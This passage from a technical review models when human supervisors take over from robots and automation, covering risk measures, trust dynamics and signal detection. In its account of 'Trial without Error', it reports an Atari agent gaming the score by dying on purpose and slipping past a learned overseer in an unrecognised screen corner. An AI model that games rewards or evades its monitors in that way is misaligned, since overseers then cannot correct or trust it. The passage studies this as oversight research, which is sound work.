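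The model predicts a false takeover whenever a supervisor's takeover point lies inside the set the robots use, because a robot at that point would still be driving straight ahead.

| Team | Takeover points inside its safe set | Predicted false takeovers, relative to standard | Observed false takeovers per trial | Observed, relative to standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 397 of 440 | 100% | 12.54 | 100% |
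| Learned | 220 of 440 | 55% | 7.31 | 58% |
| Conservative | 115 of 440 | 29% | 4.68 | 37% |

The predictions came from the marked points and the observations from a different task, so their agreement is good evidence that a boundary of this kind predicts when people step in. The reduction from the standard to the learned team was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the difference between the learned and conservative teams was not, so keeping farther from obstacles worked about as well as fitting each person. The learned team didn't earn significantly more trust than the standard team (p = 0.21). People also showed no clear preference between the learned and conservative teams (p = 0.8), even though the learned team's detours were shorter for 9 of the 11. The researchers suspect that people cared more about understanding what the robots were doing than about short paths.

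Part of the fitted margin may be an allowance for reaction time. In the example above, a robot that drives past its last turning point hits the obstacle about half a second later. Removing the obstacle within that half second still helps, so a supervisor could wait to see whether the robot turns, but people who know they need longer to react have to act earlier. The model treats variation in reaction time as part of the random error, but a constant allowance for it ends up in μ.

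### Three supervisors who take over at 3 cells

In the corridor, early takeovers with different causes can look alike until the machine changes. As before, a supervisor with a threshold of 0.15 takes over at 2 cells. Three others have reasons to take over one cell earlier.

Dina keeps a margin, which lowers her threshold to 0.05. Eli has the usual threshold of 0.15, but he believes a turn at 2 cells works only 80 per cent of the time, not 90. By his estimate, going straight at 3 cells loses 0.98 − 0.80 = 0.18. Faye also has the usual threshold and knows the true odds, but she counts each crash double, so the same move loses 0.16.

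Suppose engineers improve the cart's steering so that turns succeed 99 per cent of the time at 3 cells, 97 per cent at 2 and 90 per cent at 1.

| Supervisor | Threshold | Loss they see at 3 cells, original cart | Takes over at | Loss they see at 3 and 2 cells, improved cart | Takes over at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 0.05 | 0.08 | 3 cells | 0.02 and 0.07 | 2 cells |
| Eli | 0.15 | 0.18 | 3 cells | 0.18 at 3, if he keeps his old belief | 3 cells |
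| Faye | 0.15 | 0.16 | 3 cells | 0.04 and 0.14 | 1 cell |

If Eli learned the true odds, he would wait until 1 cell, like Faye. But he always takes over at 3 cells, so he never sees a turn at 2 and has no evidence to correct his belief.

Dina and Faye are harder to tell apart than they look in the table. If a crash is the only thing that can go wrong, counting crashes double with a threshold of 0.15, as Faye does, is the same as counting them once with a threshold of 0.075. The two act differently here only because the loss at 2 cells, 0.07, is between Dina's threshold of 0.05 and 0.075. A loss unrelated to crashes would be a clearer test. If the cart wastes time and the loss is 0.10, Dina takes over and Faye doesn't. The later section on inferring rewards and constraints covers how much of this can be learned from a log in general.

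### Risk measures

Economists and engineers have formal models of people like Faye. One is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which replaces the average cost of an action with the average over its worst outcomes:

CVaR_α(Z) = E[Z | Z ≥ v],

where Z is the uncertain cost and v is the level that Z reaches or exceeds with probability α. At α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks it approaches the worst case. Suppose a crash costs 1, everything else costs 0 and α is 0.5. The worst half of the outcomes then contains all the crashes, provided they happen less than half the time, so the average over that half is twice the crash probability. This is Faye's rule.

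CVaR is one of the coherent risk measures, which satisfy four conditions. A cost that is never higher than another can't count as riskier, adding a fixed amount to a cost raises its risk by that amount, multiplying a cost by a positive number multiplies its risk by the same number, and the risk of two costs together is at most the sum of their separate risks. A theorem shows that every such measure equals the highest average cost under any probability distribution in some set. For CVaR at 0.5, the set contains every distribution that at most doubles the chance of any outcome. Faye therefore decides as if the original cart's turn at 2 cells failed 20 per cent of the time. Eli believes this is the true failure rate, but her figure falls when the cart improves and his may not.

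*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) used the theorem to infer both a person's cost function and the set of probability distributions that explains their caution. A set can also represent a dislike of not knowing the odds. Offered a prize for drawing a red ball, most people prefer an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls to one with an unknown mixture, and they still do when the prize is for black. No single belief about the second urn explains both choices. The supervisor of a new robot is in a similar position, since nobody yet knows how often it fails.

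Ten people drove a simulated car behind an erratic lead car, with instructions to follow closely without colliding. Every 1.5 seconds the lead car did nothing, accelerated, braked or changed lanes, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which the participants did not know. Singh and colleagues fitted their risk-sensitive model to one minute of each person's driving and tested it on another minute, against a risk-neutral model. The risk-sensitive model predicted following distance better for all ten, by 3 to 22 per cent.

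The largest gain was for a driver who stayed about six car lengths behind. The model explained this distance with a set of beliefs in which the car ahead braked 50 to 85 per cent of the time. For another driver, who stayed about three car lengths behind, the two models did equally well. Singh and colleagues argue that changing the costs alone can't account for caution, because both models assigned similar costs to the most cautious driver but predicted different driving. The ten participants were driving, not supervising, but a supervisor deciding how close is too close faces much the same problem.

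### Small chances that loom large

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed in 1979 and revised in 1992, changes both the rewards and the probabilities. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, used the later version to predict the choices of people working near robots. A reward R counts as

v(R) = R^α for gains and −λ(−R)^β for losses,

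where λ above 1 makes a loss hurt more than an equal gain pleases. (The α and β here have nothing to do with the earlier ones.) The probability p of a loss counts as

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ).

Tversky and Kahneman estimated δ at 0.69. At that value, people weight a 5 per cent chance as if it were about 11 per cent and a 95 per cent chance as if it were 85 per cent.

This form of caution fades slowly as machines improve. If a robot's failure rate falls from 2 to 1 per cent, the real risk halves, but the weight it gets falls only from about 6.2 to 4.0 per cent. Under Faye's doubling, the weight would halve too.

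In Kwon and colleagues' first experiment, 30 people imagined driving a rental car towards a yellow light. Running a red light meant a $500 ticket, and stopping meant a fine for returning the car late. When the chance of a red light was only 5 per cent, running the light was the better choice on average, yet most people stopped. A model based on prospect theory predicted these choices much better than one that assumes people pick the option with the higher expected reward, with some random error.

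In the second experiment, people worked with a robot arm to stack cups into a tower. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80 per cent of the time, so it was worth 21 on average, only 1 point more. In the laboratory part, which had only ten participants, 75 per cent of trials ended with the stable tower. In a check where one option was far better, participants in the driving experiment chose it 93 per cent of the time. Risk aversion therefore seems to matter most when two options are nearly equal in value, as they are for a supervisor whose value gap is close to the threshold.

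Time pressure makes people even more cautious. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) had 315 people rate outcomes at a junction where an automated car advises whether to avoid oncoming traffic. On a scale from −10 to 10, avoiding a real danger averaged 5.57 and ignoring it −3.96. When there was no danger, avoiding averaged 0.25 and driving on 2.77. Based on these averages, avoiding has the higher expected rating whenever the chance of real danger is above about 21 per cent.

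In a simulator, another 54 people with plenty of time came within about 15 per cent of the best score that such ratings allowed. A third group of 54 had too little time and tended to avoid the traffic whatever the system advised. The system was right 90 per cent of the time, so when it advised driving on, the chance of danger was around 10 per cent, well below 21 per cent. Participants pressed a key instead of steering, but the result suggests that a hurried takeover is weaker evidence of a person's values than a considered one.

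### How a learner inherits caution

A learner that assumes the wrong cause of an early takeover can mistake a supervisor's false belief about the system for a strong dislike of crashes. Suppose the learner knows the cart's true crash probabilities and Eli's threshold of 0.15, and wrongly assumes that Eli knows the probabilities too. It can then explain his takeover at 3 cells, where the true probability is 0.08, only if a crash is at least 1.9 times as bad for him as it is in the scoring, because 1.9 × 0.08 is about 0.15.

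Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, measured a related error in a simulation of a robot moving among pedestrians. Simulated users compared pairs of robot actions with uncertain outcomes, judging by either expected reward or prospect theory. When the users followed prospect theory, a learner that assumed expected reward kept choosing worse actions even with more data, while a learner that fitted the users' attitude to risk kept improving. When the users judged by expected reward, the simpler learner did best, so fitting risk attitudes can worsen performance when it isn't needed. The experiment had no human participants, so it doesn't show which case is more common among people.

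A safety margin learned from one machine can also be too cautious for another. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that, under ideal conditions, an algorithm that infers a forbidden region from safe demonstrations finds every state from which failure is inevitable, not just the obstacle itself. An expert never enters either, so the demonstrations can't distinguish them. The region's size depends on how well the demonstrator's machine steers. In the earlier example, a robot that turns at 0.75 radians a second has to start turning 3.00 units from the obstacle's centre. A robot that turns at 1 radian a second could wait until 2.65 units, but if it uses the first robot's region it will also turn at 3.00. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning from several machines that steer differently and forbidding only the states that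 all of them avoid, but they have not yet tested this.

Turning far from the drop becomes a disadvantage when the cart has something to collect near it. Suppose a parcel worth 0.10 lies 2 cells from the drop. With the original cart, fetching it and turning there is worth 0.90 + 0.10 = 1.00, the same as turning at 4 cells. With the improved cart, it is worth 1.07. A cart that has learned never to go straight at 3 cells can't reach the parcel, so it won't discover that the trip has become worthwhile.

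### A blocker that imitates its overseer

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, designed a system to copy a supervisor's caution. A person watched a learning agent play an Atari video game for about four and a half hours and blocked every action they considered catastrophic. For each blocked action, the system substituted a safe one and penalized the agent. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it supervised another 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed.

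The Blocker scores each action and blocks those that score above a cut-off. Saunders and colleagues set the cut-off low so that the Blocker would miss as few catastrophes as possible, and accepted that it would sometimes block harmless actions. The Blocker is therefore more cautious than the person it imitates. In the corridor, a Blocker trained on takeovers at 3 cells might well block some moves at 4 too.

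In two of the three games, Pong and Space Invaders, the agent played well without a single catastrophe. In Pong, the researchers arbitrarily chose a strip at the bottom of the screen as the forbidden zone, and the agent always stayed out of it. In Space Invaders, the catastrophe was shooting one's own barriers, which rules out firing through a slit in them. The agents in these experiments had not used that tactic, so the ban did not hurt their play, but it might have limited a better player.

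The third game, Road Runner, was harder because the agent could score more by dying at the right moment and repeating an easy level. The first Blocker prevented this for 16 million frames, until the agent found a way to die in a corner of the screen that the Blocker did not recognise as dangerous. After the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, the death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Without supervision, it was 0.005. A learned overseer can therefore block familiar harmless actions too often and still miss unfamiliar dangerous ones.

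Training data for such an overseer also takes longer to collect when the agent is cautious. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed by multiplying the time per observation, the number of observations per catastrophe, and the number of catastrophes needed. In Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about four and a half hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it tried to enter it only about once in 100,000 observations. At that rate, collecting the same data would have taken about 110 days.

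### When caution is worth inheriting

Supervisors who know they sometimes react late have good reason to keep a margin. Suppose a corridor supervisor acts one cell later than intended one time in five. Takeovers then succeed 86 per cent of the time if the supervisor aims for 2 cells (0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.70), 96 per cent for 3 cells, and 99.6 per cent for 4 cells. A learned policy that reacts faster than a person needs a smaller margin, but it inherits one sized for the person's reactions.

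*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) warns that a predicted safety margin can look adequate but mislead when the machine's perception, or its prediction of how a person will move, is uncertain. It describes judging an action by a low estimate of its clearance, one that the real clearance will probably exceed. It also argues that safety should shape the robot's plans from the start, because a safeguard that acts only at the boundary may have to intervene abruptly or may have no safe action left. By this argument, the standard robots of McPherson and colleagues, which turned at the last possible moment, were badly designed even if they never hit an obstacle they had detected.

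If robots turn before the point at which their supervisor would worry, the supervisor can also tell that a robot driving past this point has missed the obstacle, so removing it is never a false takeover. McPherson and colleagues prove this for a supervisor without random error. For one with random error, they propose turning still earlier, at μ + 2σ, which should avoid about 97 per cent of the points where the supervisor would have stepped in. The robots then take longer routes, but this is probably worthwhile when the supervisor has many robots to watch.

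Recent methods try to keep the useful part of human guidance and let the robot depart from the rest. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* lets the robot deviate from the human's action by at most κσ(s), where σ(s) is how much human actions vary in state s and κ is a constant. The robot stays close to people where they act consistently and follows its own estimate of future reward where they don't. On real manipulation tasks, the method reached a 90 per cent success rate in at most half the time that HIL-SERL needed. But if a supervisor is consistently cautious and always turns at 3 cells, σ is 0 there, so the method would hold the cart most tightly to that turn. Unlike the Blocker, the intervention agent of Lin and colleagues keeps learning along with the robot and learns when to return control, so its caution can change as the robot improves.

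Testing whether old caution is still justified is itself risky. Rejecting Eli's belief that turns at 2 cells work only 80 per cent of the time, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, would take 14 successful turns in a row from that distance. The improved cart now makes each of these turns successfully 97 per cent of the time, but it would still have about a 35 per cent chance of crashing at least once in 14 attempts. That may be acceptable for a cart carrying parcels, but for one carrying passengers it would be better to test in simulation or leave Eli's caution in place.

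## Trust and self-confidence: when operators return to manual control

An operator's willingness to take over can also depend on how good they think the machine is compared with themselves. Psychologists who study industrial control rooms call the operator's estimate of the machine trust and their estimate of themselves self-confidence. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust more broadly, as an attitude about whether an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose by it. The models below mostly need only the narrower sense of how well the operator expects the automation to do the task.

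### The pasteurisation plant

In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated plant that pasteurised orange juice. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the first experiment. Participants controlled two pumps and a heater, and could set each to automatic or manual. Over three days they completed 10 training and 50 experimental trials, rating their trust on a 10-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and fell sharply after the faults.

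Lee and Moray fitted a time-series equation to the ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report that Lee and Moray reviewed, give its coefficients:

T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1)

T is trust on trial t, and P is the plant's performance as a percentage of the best possible. F codes the size of the fault, from 1 (the pump missed its setting by 15 per cent) to 4 (35 per cent).

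Suppose performance stays at 80 per cent. Without faults, trust settles at 9.1. A size 4 fault on a single trial lowers it to 6.2, and it recovers to 8.6 on the next trial and 8.8 on the one after. If the fault persists, trust keeps falling for several trials and levels off at about 5.0. In reality, performance would probably drop too and lower trust further.

Terms for two or three trials back did not improve the fit, so Lee and Moray left them out. The equation still gives older faults some influence, because each trust rating depends on the one before it.

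Lee and Moray then asked whether trust determined who was in control. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, his doctoral thesis, reports that trust alone was not enough and that the model also needed self-confidence. Raeth and Reising give the form of the equation:

A(t) = φ A(t−1) + a₁ [T(t) − SC(t)] + a₂ B + noise

A is how much the operator uses the automation, SC is self-confidence and B is the operator's personal bias for or against automation. The weight φ represents inertia. If φ is above 0, an operator who used the automation on the last trial tends to use it again, even if trust and self-confidence are now equal. With the biases included, the time-series model accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variance in the use of the three automatic controllers. A further experiment with different faults gave the same result, and the fitted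 biases matched the operators' general attitudes towards automation.

Raeth and Reising adapted this equation to fighter pilots by setting self-confidence at 100 minus the level of danger. Their simulated pilots therefore hand more work to a functioning automatic system as danger grows, whereas a supervisor with a safety margin takes over when danger is near. Either response could make sense, since a pilot under fire may have too much to do by hand. But the same report cites experiments by Victor Riley in which people relied less on automation when errors would have serious consequences and the automation had already proved unreliable.

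### Trust in the corridor

In the corridor, we can define trust as the supervisor's estimate of the chance that the cart will turn by itself at its current cell. The supervisor loses the value gap by leaving the cart alone only if it goes straight, so the expected loss is (1 − trust) × gap. If taking over requires an effort of 0.05, the supervisor takes over when the expected loss is larger than 0.05.

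With no trust, the supervisor takes over at 3 cells, where the gap is 0.08. With trust at 0.6, the expected loss at 3 cells is only 0.032, and the supervisor takes over at 2 cells, where the expected loss is 0.08. With trust at 0.9, the supervisor takes over at 1 cell.

This assumes that the supervisor thinks their own turns are as good as the cart's. Suppose they think their own turns succeed only 0.9 times as often. The gain from taking over is then

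SC × p − [trust × p + (1 − trust) × SC × p′],

where p is the cart's chance of a successful turn at this cell, p′ is its chance at the next one, and SC is 0.9. The part in brackets is the value of waiting.

| Trust | Threshold that gives the same takeovers at full self-confidence | Takeover at full self-confidence | Takeover at self-confidence 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 3 cells | 3 cells |
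| 0.6 | 0.125 | 2 cells | 1 cell |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 cell | Never |

A small loss of self-confidence has little effect on a supervisor who expects nothing from the cart, but it stops one who trusts the cart from acting. At 1 cell, there is no later chance to turn, so p′ is 0 and the gain becomes (SC − trust) × p. Lee and Moray's difference between trust and self-confidence is therefore a special case of the value gap, in which the operator must choose one controller permanently.

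The second column of the table shows a problem with learning from takeovers. A supervisor with trust of 0.6 and one with no trust and a threshold of 0.125 leave identical logs. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to change how often the cart turns by itself, which should alter trust but not the threshold. The mental model in MILE is ambiguous in the same way because high expectations of the robot and a high cost of acting both delay a takeover.

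### Why operators switch late

A rule that compares trust with self-confidence at each moment would make an operator switch back and forth whenever the two were nearly equal. Real operators seldom did this. They tended to use the automation for a whole trial or not at all, and they switched some time after the machine's performance changed. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, built a model to reproduce both patterns.

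Decision field theory describes a person who is weighing two options. Their attention moves between the possible outcomes, each moment adds a little evidence for one side, and they choose once the total passes a threshold. Gao and Lee extended it to a series of decisions. In their model, the operator first updates a belief B about how capable the automation is:

B(n) = B(n−1) + [C − B(n−1)] / b₁,

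where C is its true capability at the previous step and b₁ is larger when the display is harder to read. Trust follows the belief with a delay:

T(n) = (1 − s) T(n−1) + s B(n) + noise.

Self-confidence follows the operator's belief about their own ability in the same way. The operator switches to manual control when trust minus self-confidence falls below −θ, and returns to automatic control when this difference rises above θ.

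This example uses Gao and Lee's values (b₁ = 2, s = 0.5, θ = 0.27), ignores the noise, and keeps self-confidence at 0.6. A fault cuts the automation's capability from 0.9 to 0.1.

| Steps after the fault | Belief | Trust | Trust minus self-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.35 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.35 |

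An operator who only compared trust with self-confidence would take over at step 2. The operator in Gao and Lee's model takes over at step 4, when the fault is no worse than it was at step 1. A learner that attributes the takeover to the step just before it would pick a step at which nothing new happened.

Because of the threshold, the operator's choice also depends on the current mode. When the difference is −0.10, an operator using the automation keeps it on, and one in manual control stays in manual. A one-step rule would predict the same choice for both.

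Suppose an engineer repairs the automation just after the operator has switched it off. If the operator can still see how well it would have done, trust recovers and they switch it back on seven steps later. With some machines, such as a photocopier's automatic sorter, a person can judge the automation only by using it. The operator in Gao and Lee's model then drifts back towards their original belief, closing a fraction 1/b₀ of the distance at each step. With b₀ at 50, Gao and Lee's value, and an original belief of 0.9, the switch back would take about 160 steps without noise. Noise would usually shorten that, but it would still take much longer than seven steps.

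Gao and Lee suggest that this explains why trust recovered quickly in some earlier experiments and not in others. It also means that a long period of manual control after a takeover is weak evidence that the machine is still performing badly, because the operator may have had no chance to find out that it has improved.

The model was tested on data from 24 people who had run another version of the pasteurisation plant. Faults of growing size affected either the automatic or the manual controls, and some participants heard a continuous sound linked to the state of the plant while others heard unrelated noise. The model accounted for 74 to 79 per cent of the variance in how much people used the automation in the four conditions.

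Gao and Lee also changed one parameter at a time in the condition where the fit was 79 per cent. The fit fell to 6 per cent without the threshold, and to 4 per cent with a threshold so high that operators never reconsidered. But it was still 77 per cent when trust had no delay of its own (s = 1). The data therefore support a threshold for switching much more strongly than they support slow-moving trust, although the ratings do show trust changing gradually. Gao and Lee chose the parameters partly by fitting them to the same data, and they acknowledge that the model needs testing on other tasks.

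### Inferring trust from takeovers

Asking people to rate their trust every few minutes is impractical outside a laboratory. Xu and Dudek (2015), in *OPTIMo*, treat trust as a hidden quantity and estimate it from what the person does, including when they take over. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, set out its equations. A person supervises a robot through a series of tasks and occasionally steps in. In each period, the expected change in trust depends on how well the robot is performing and whether it has improved:

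expected change in trust = w₀ + w₁ p + w₂ (p − p_before),

where p is the robot's performance. The probability of a takeover depends on trust:

P(takeover) = S(v₀ + v₁ × trust + v₂ × change in trust + v₃ e).

S is a curve that turns any number into a probability. The model includes the variable e to mark a change of task, because a person may take over just to start the robot on something new. It also uses the person's occasional reports of their trust and whether it has gone up or down.

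Bayes' rule then gives an estimate of trust. Suppose a supervisor with low trust takes over in 40 per cent of periods and one with high trust in 5 per cent, and the two levels start out equally likely. A takeover raises the probability of low trust from 50 to 89 per cent. A period without one lowers it to 39 per cent. A takeover therefore changes the robot's estimate more than a period without one, although takeovers are less common.

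According to Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, the model accurately predicted behaviour in a laboratory simulation, but neither the model nor the experiment accounted for risk. The model also implies that if a robot performs equally well in every period, the expected change in trust is the same each time, however long the human and robot have worked together. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) criticises models of this type for that reason. It favours the beta distribution, in which trust is the weighted share of successes so far, so each new event counts for less as the record grows. On one dataset, a beta distribution model by Guo and Yang predicted trust better than the models of Lee and Moray and of Xu and Dudek.

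A robot can also use its estimate of trust to choose what to do next. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) introduces the trust-POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model for planning when part of the state is hidden. In this case, the robot has to clear a table and can see which objects remain, but the person's trust, represented on a seven-point scale, is hidden. The robot updates its estimate of trust by observing whether the person lets it move an object or steps in. In the robot's model, successful moves tend to raise trust, and the robot plans to maximize reward over the whole task.

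A robot had to move plastic bottles, a can and a wine glass from a table, and the glass carried the highest reward. A robot that considered only the next reward reached for the glass first, and people with little trust in it stepped in. A robot using the trust-POMDP moved the three bottles first and left the glass until its estimate of the person's trust was high enough. In tests with 201 people online and 20 people working with a real robot, the human-robot team did better with the trust-POMDP than with the robot that considered only the next reward.

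In this task, the robot can build trust without extra work, because it has to clear the bottles anyway. Moving the glass first was risky only because of the person's expectations, and the robot was no better at handling glasses after moving three bottles. A learner that took the early takeover as evidence that the robot grips glasses poorly would therefore be mistaken. *When To Seek Help* (2024) applies the same idea to a supervised robot that decides when to ask for help, and argues that robots need a model of how trust affects people's behaviour.

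### Does trust explain takeovers?

The evidence that trust and takeovers go together comes mostly from process-control simulations. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, found a strong correlation between operators' trust in automation and their use of it. Operators rejected automation they distrusted and used manual control instead. Later evidence for this link is weaker. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it, and found that the correlation across people was quite low on average. In experiments that made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence.

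These results are compatible if trust mainly explains changes in one person's behavior, more than differences between people. Lee's model uses data from the same operators over many trials and includes a separate bias for each. Suppose Gita rates her trust at 0.8 but enjoys manual control, while Hal rates his at 0.5 but prefers automation. Each might take over after losing 0.2 of trust, so changes in trust would predict both takeovers. Gita may still use the machine less than Hal, even though she trusts it more.

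That can't be the whole explanation, because trust also failed to predict use in a recent study that measured the same people repeatedly. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 US military aviators complete four trials in a flight-related simulation with four subtasks they could automate. Neither general trust in automation nor the trust they reported after each trial predicted how they used it. They were more likely to switch the automation on for subtasks that changed continuously, such as tracking a target, and more likely to accept its prompts when their workload was high. With 17 people and four trials each, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of trust, though it did detect effects of workload and type of subtask.

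Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, found that people's use of automation depended on how heavy the workload felt to them and on changes in the difference between their trust and self-confidence.

In the corridor, a higher workload can have the same effect on takeovers as greater trust. If a supervisor with no trust in the cart is also answering the phone, the effort of taking over may rise from 0.05 to 0.15. They then take over at 2 cells, as an undistracted supervisor with trust of 0.6 would. An algorithm that infers trust from takeovers would wrongly estimate that the supervisor's trust had increased.

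Overall trust in a machine may also be too coarse to predict whether people will delegate a particular task to it. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2020) asked people online whether they would delegate control of a simulated drone in various tasks. Participants' overall trust correlated strongly with their estimates of the drone's capability and intentions, but did not by itself determine whether they delegated a given task.

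Researchers sometimes avoid these difficulties by treating the behaviour as the measure of trust. Ranes and colleagues list taking manual control among the behavioural indicators they recommend for aviation. This is reasonable if the aim is to monitor an operator, but trust measured this way can't explain why the operator took over. Trust ratings can also be partly circular. In Lee and Moray's first experiment, participants rated their trust after each trial, so people who had just spent six minutes running a pump by hand may have given lower ratings to justify their choice.

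Even independent ratings of trust add nothing to a prediction of takeovers if trust depends only on past faults and performance, as in Lee and Moray's equation, because the prediction could use those directly. But Yang and colleagues found that trust can change when faults and performance do not. In their experiment, 75 people did a memory test with help from an automated adviser, and the same kind of error by the adviser lowered trust more when the person's final answer was wrong. People apparently blamed the adviser more when its mistake harmed their own results.

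If supervisors react in the same way, a successful takeover should protect a robot's reputation and a clumsy one should damage it, even when the robot made the same mistake. The experiment measured ratings and involved no takeovers, so we don't know whether later takeovers would also change. This would be fairly easy to test in a simulator, where the researcher can control how each takeover ends.

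Operators also monitored automation more often when they distrusted it, both in Lee's fourth experiment and in Muir and Moray's work. So when a supervisor doesn't intervene, the more they trust the automation, the more likely it is that they weren't watching.

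## Signal detection: telling failures apart and being ready to act

Supervisors who pay close attention can still be unsure whether a robot is failing. An arm that swings wide of a glass may have lost track of it or may just be taking a longer route. A supervisor might take over because they can tell which is happening, or because they act at the slightest doubt. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint sights and sounds, measures this ability to tell failures apart separately from the readiness to act. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI systems and have to notice inaccurate or unfair outputs.

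### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose that in each episode of a task the system is either failing or sound, meaning it would cope if left alone. If the system is failing, taking over is a hit and not taking over is a miss. If it is sound, taking over is a false takeover, called a false alarm in the literature, and not taking over is a correct rejection.

The theory assumes that everything the supervisor sees adds up to one number, x, which is higher the worse the system looks. The view is imperfect, so x varies between episodes. It follows one bell curve for sound systems and another, further up the scale, for failing ones. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The supervisor takes over when x exceeds the criterion, c, measured from the midpoint between the peaks. (This c is unrelated to the effort cost in MILE.) Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective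 Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, give the standard formulas, where H is the hit rate and F is the rate of false takeovers among sound episodes:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.84) is 1 and z(0.16) is −1. A supervisor who catches 84 per cent of failures and takes over from 16 per cent of sound systems has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. One who catches 93 per cent but takes over from 31 per cent also has a d′ of 2, with a c of −0.5. The two supervisors distinguish failing systems from sound ones equally well, but the second needs less evidence before taking over.

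### The ideal cutoff

The best criterion depends on how often the system fails and on what each outcome is worth. After seeing x, the supervisor should take over if

P(failing | x) × (V_hit − V_miss) > P(sound | x) × (V_quiet − V_false),

where each V is the pay-off of an outcome and V_quiet belongs to the correct rejection. The left side is the expected gain from taking over if the system is failing, and the right side is the expected loss if it is sound. By Bayes' rule, the odds of failure after seeing x are the odds beforehand, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely x is from a failing system than from a sound one. The supervisor should therefore take over when

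likelihood ratio > [(1 − p)/p] × (V_quiet − V_false)/(V_hit − V_miss).

The right side is the ideal cutoff. For two bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio is exp(d′x), so the best criterion is c = ln(cutoff)/d′.

Suppose the system fails in 10 per cent of episodes, a miss is 20 times as bad as a false takeover, and correct decisions carry no penalty. The cutoff is 9 × 1/20 = 0.45, so the supervisor should take over even when what they see is twice as likely under a sound system as under a failing one. With a d′ of 2, the criterion is −0.40. If engineers reduce the failure rate to 1 per cent, the cutoff rises to 99/20 = 4.95 and the criterion, at the same d′, to 0.80.

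| Per 1,000 episodes, ideal supervisor with d′ = 2 | Failures in 10% | Failures in 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 92 of 100 | 5.8 of 10 |
| Failures missed | 8% | 42% |
| False takeovers | 247 of 900 (27%) | 36 of 990 (3.6%) |
| Share of takeovers that were false | 73% | 86% |
| Share of silent episodes that hid a failure | 1.2% | 0.4% |

In both columns, the supervisor takes over once the chance of failure exceeds 1 in 21, where the expected losses from a 20-point miss and a 1-point false takeover are equal. A system that fails 10 per cent of the time is above that threshold before the supervisor sees any evidence, so they need evidence to stay out, whereas the improved system starts below it and they need evidence to step in. With the improved system, the supervisor misses 42 per cent of failures, but this criterion gives the lowest average loss, at 0.12 points per episode, compared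 with 0.29 for keeping the old criterion and 0.20 for never taking over.

In the corridor, the pay-offs change from cell to cell. Suppose the cart has a 10 per cent chance of failing to turn at its current cell, and a takeover takes an effort of 0.05 whether or not it was needed. The cutoff is then 9 × 0.05/(gap − 0.05), which is 15 at 3 cells, 3 at 2 cells and 0.69 at 1 cell. At 4 cells, the gap is smaller than the effort, so no evidence would justify acting. A supervisor with no evidence waits until 1 cell, like the supervisor with trust of 0.9 in the previous section. A supervisor with a d′ of 2 would take over from 36 per cent of failing carts at 3 cells and fewer than 1 per cent of working ones.

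### What a learner gets from these takeovers

A learner that treats every takeover as the machine's error, as penalty methods like RLIF do, would misjudge 73 per cent of the takeovers in the first column and 86 per cent in the second. The penalties are still informative, because failing systems draw takeovers more than three times as often as sound ones. If false takeovers fall at random, a learner can average them out over many episodes. But if a sound behaviour always looks dangerous, such as passing close to a glass under perfect control, the supervisor will keep interrupting it, and more data will reinforce the learner's error.

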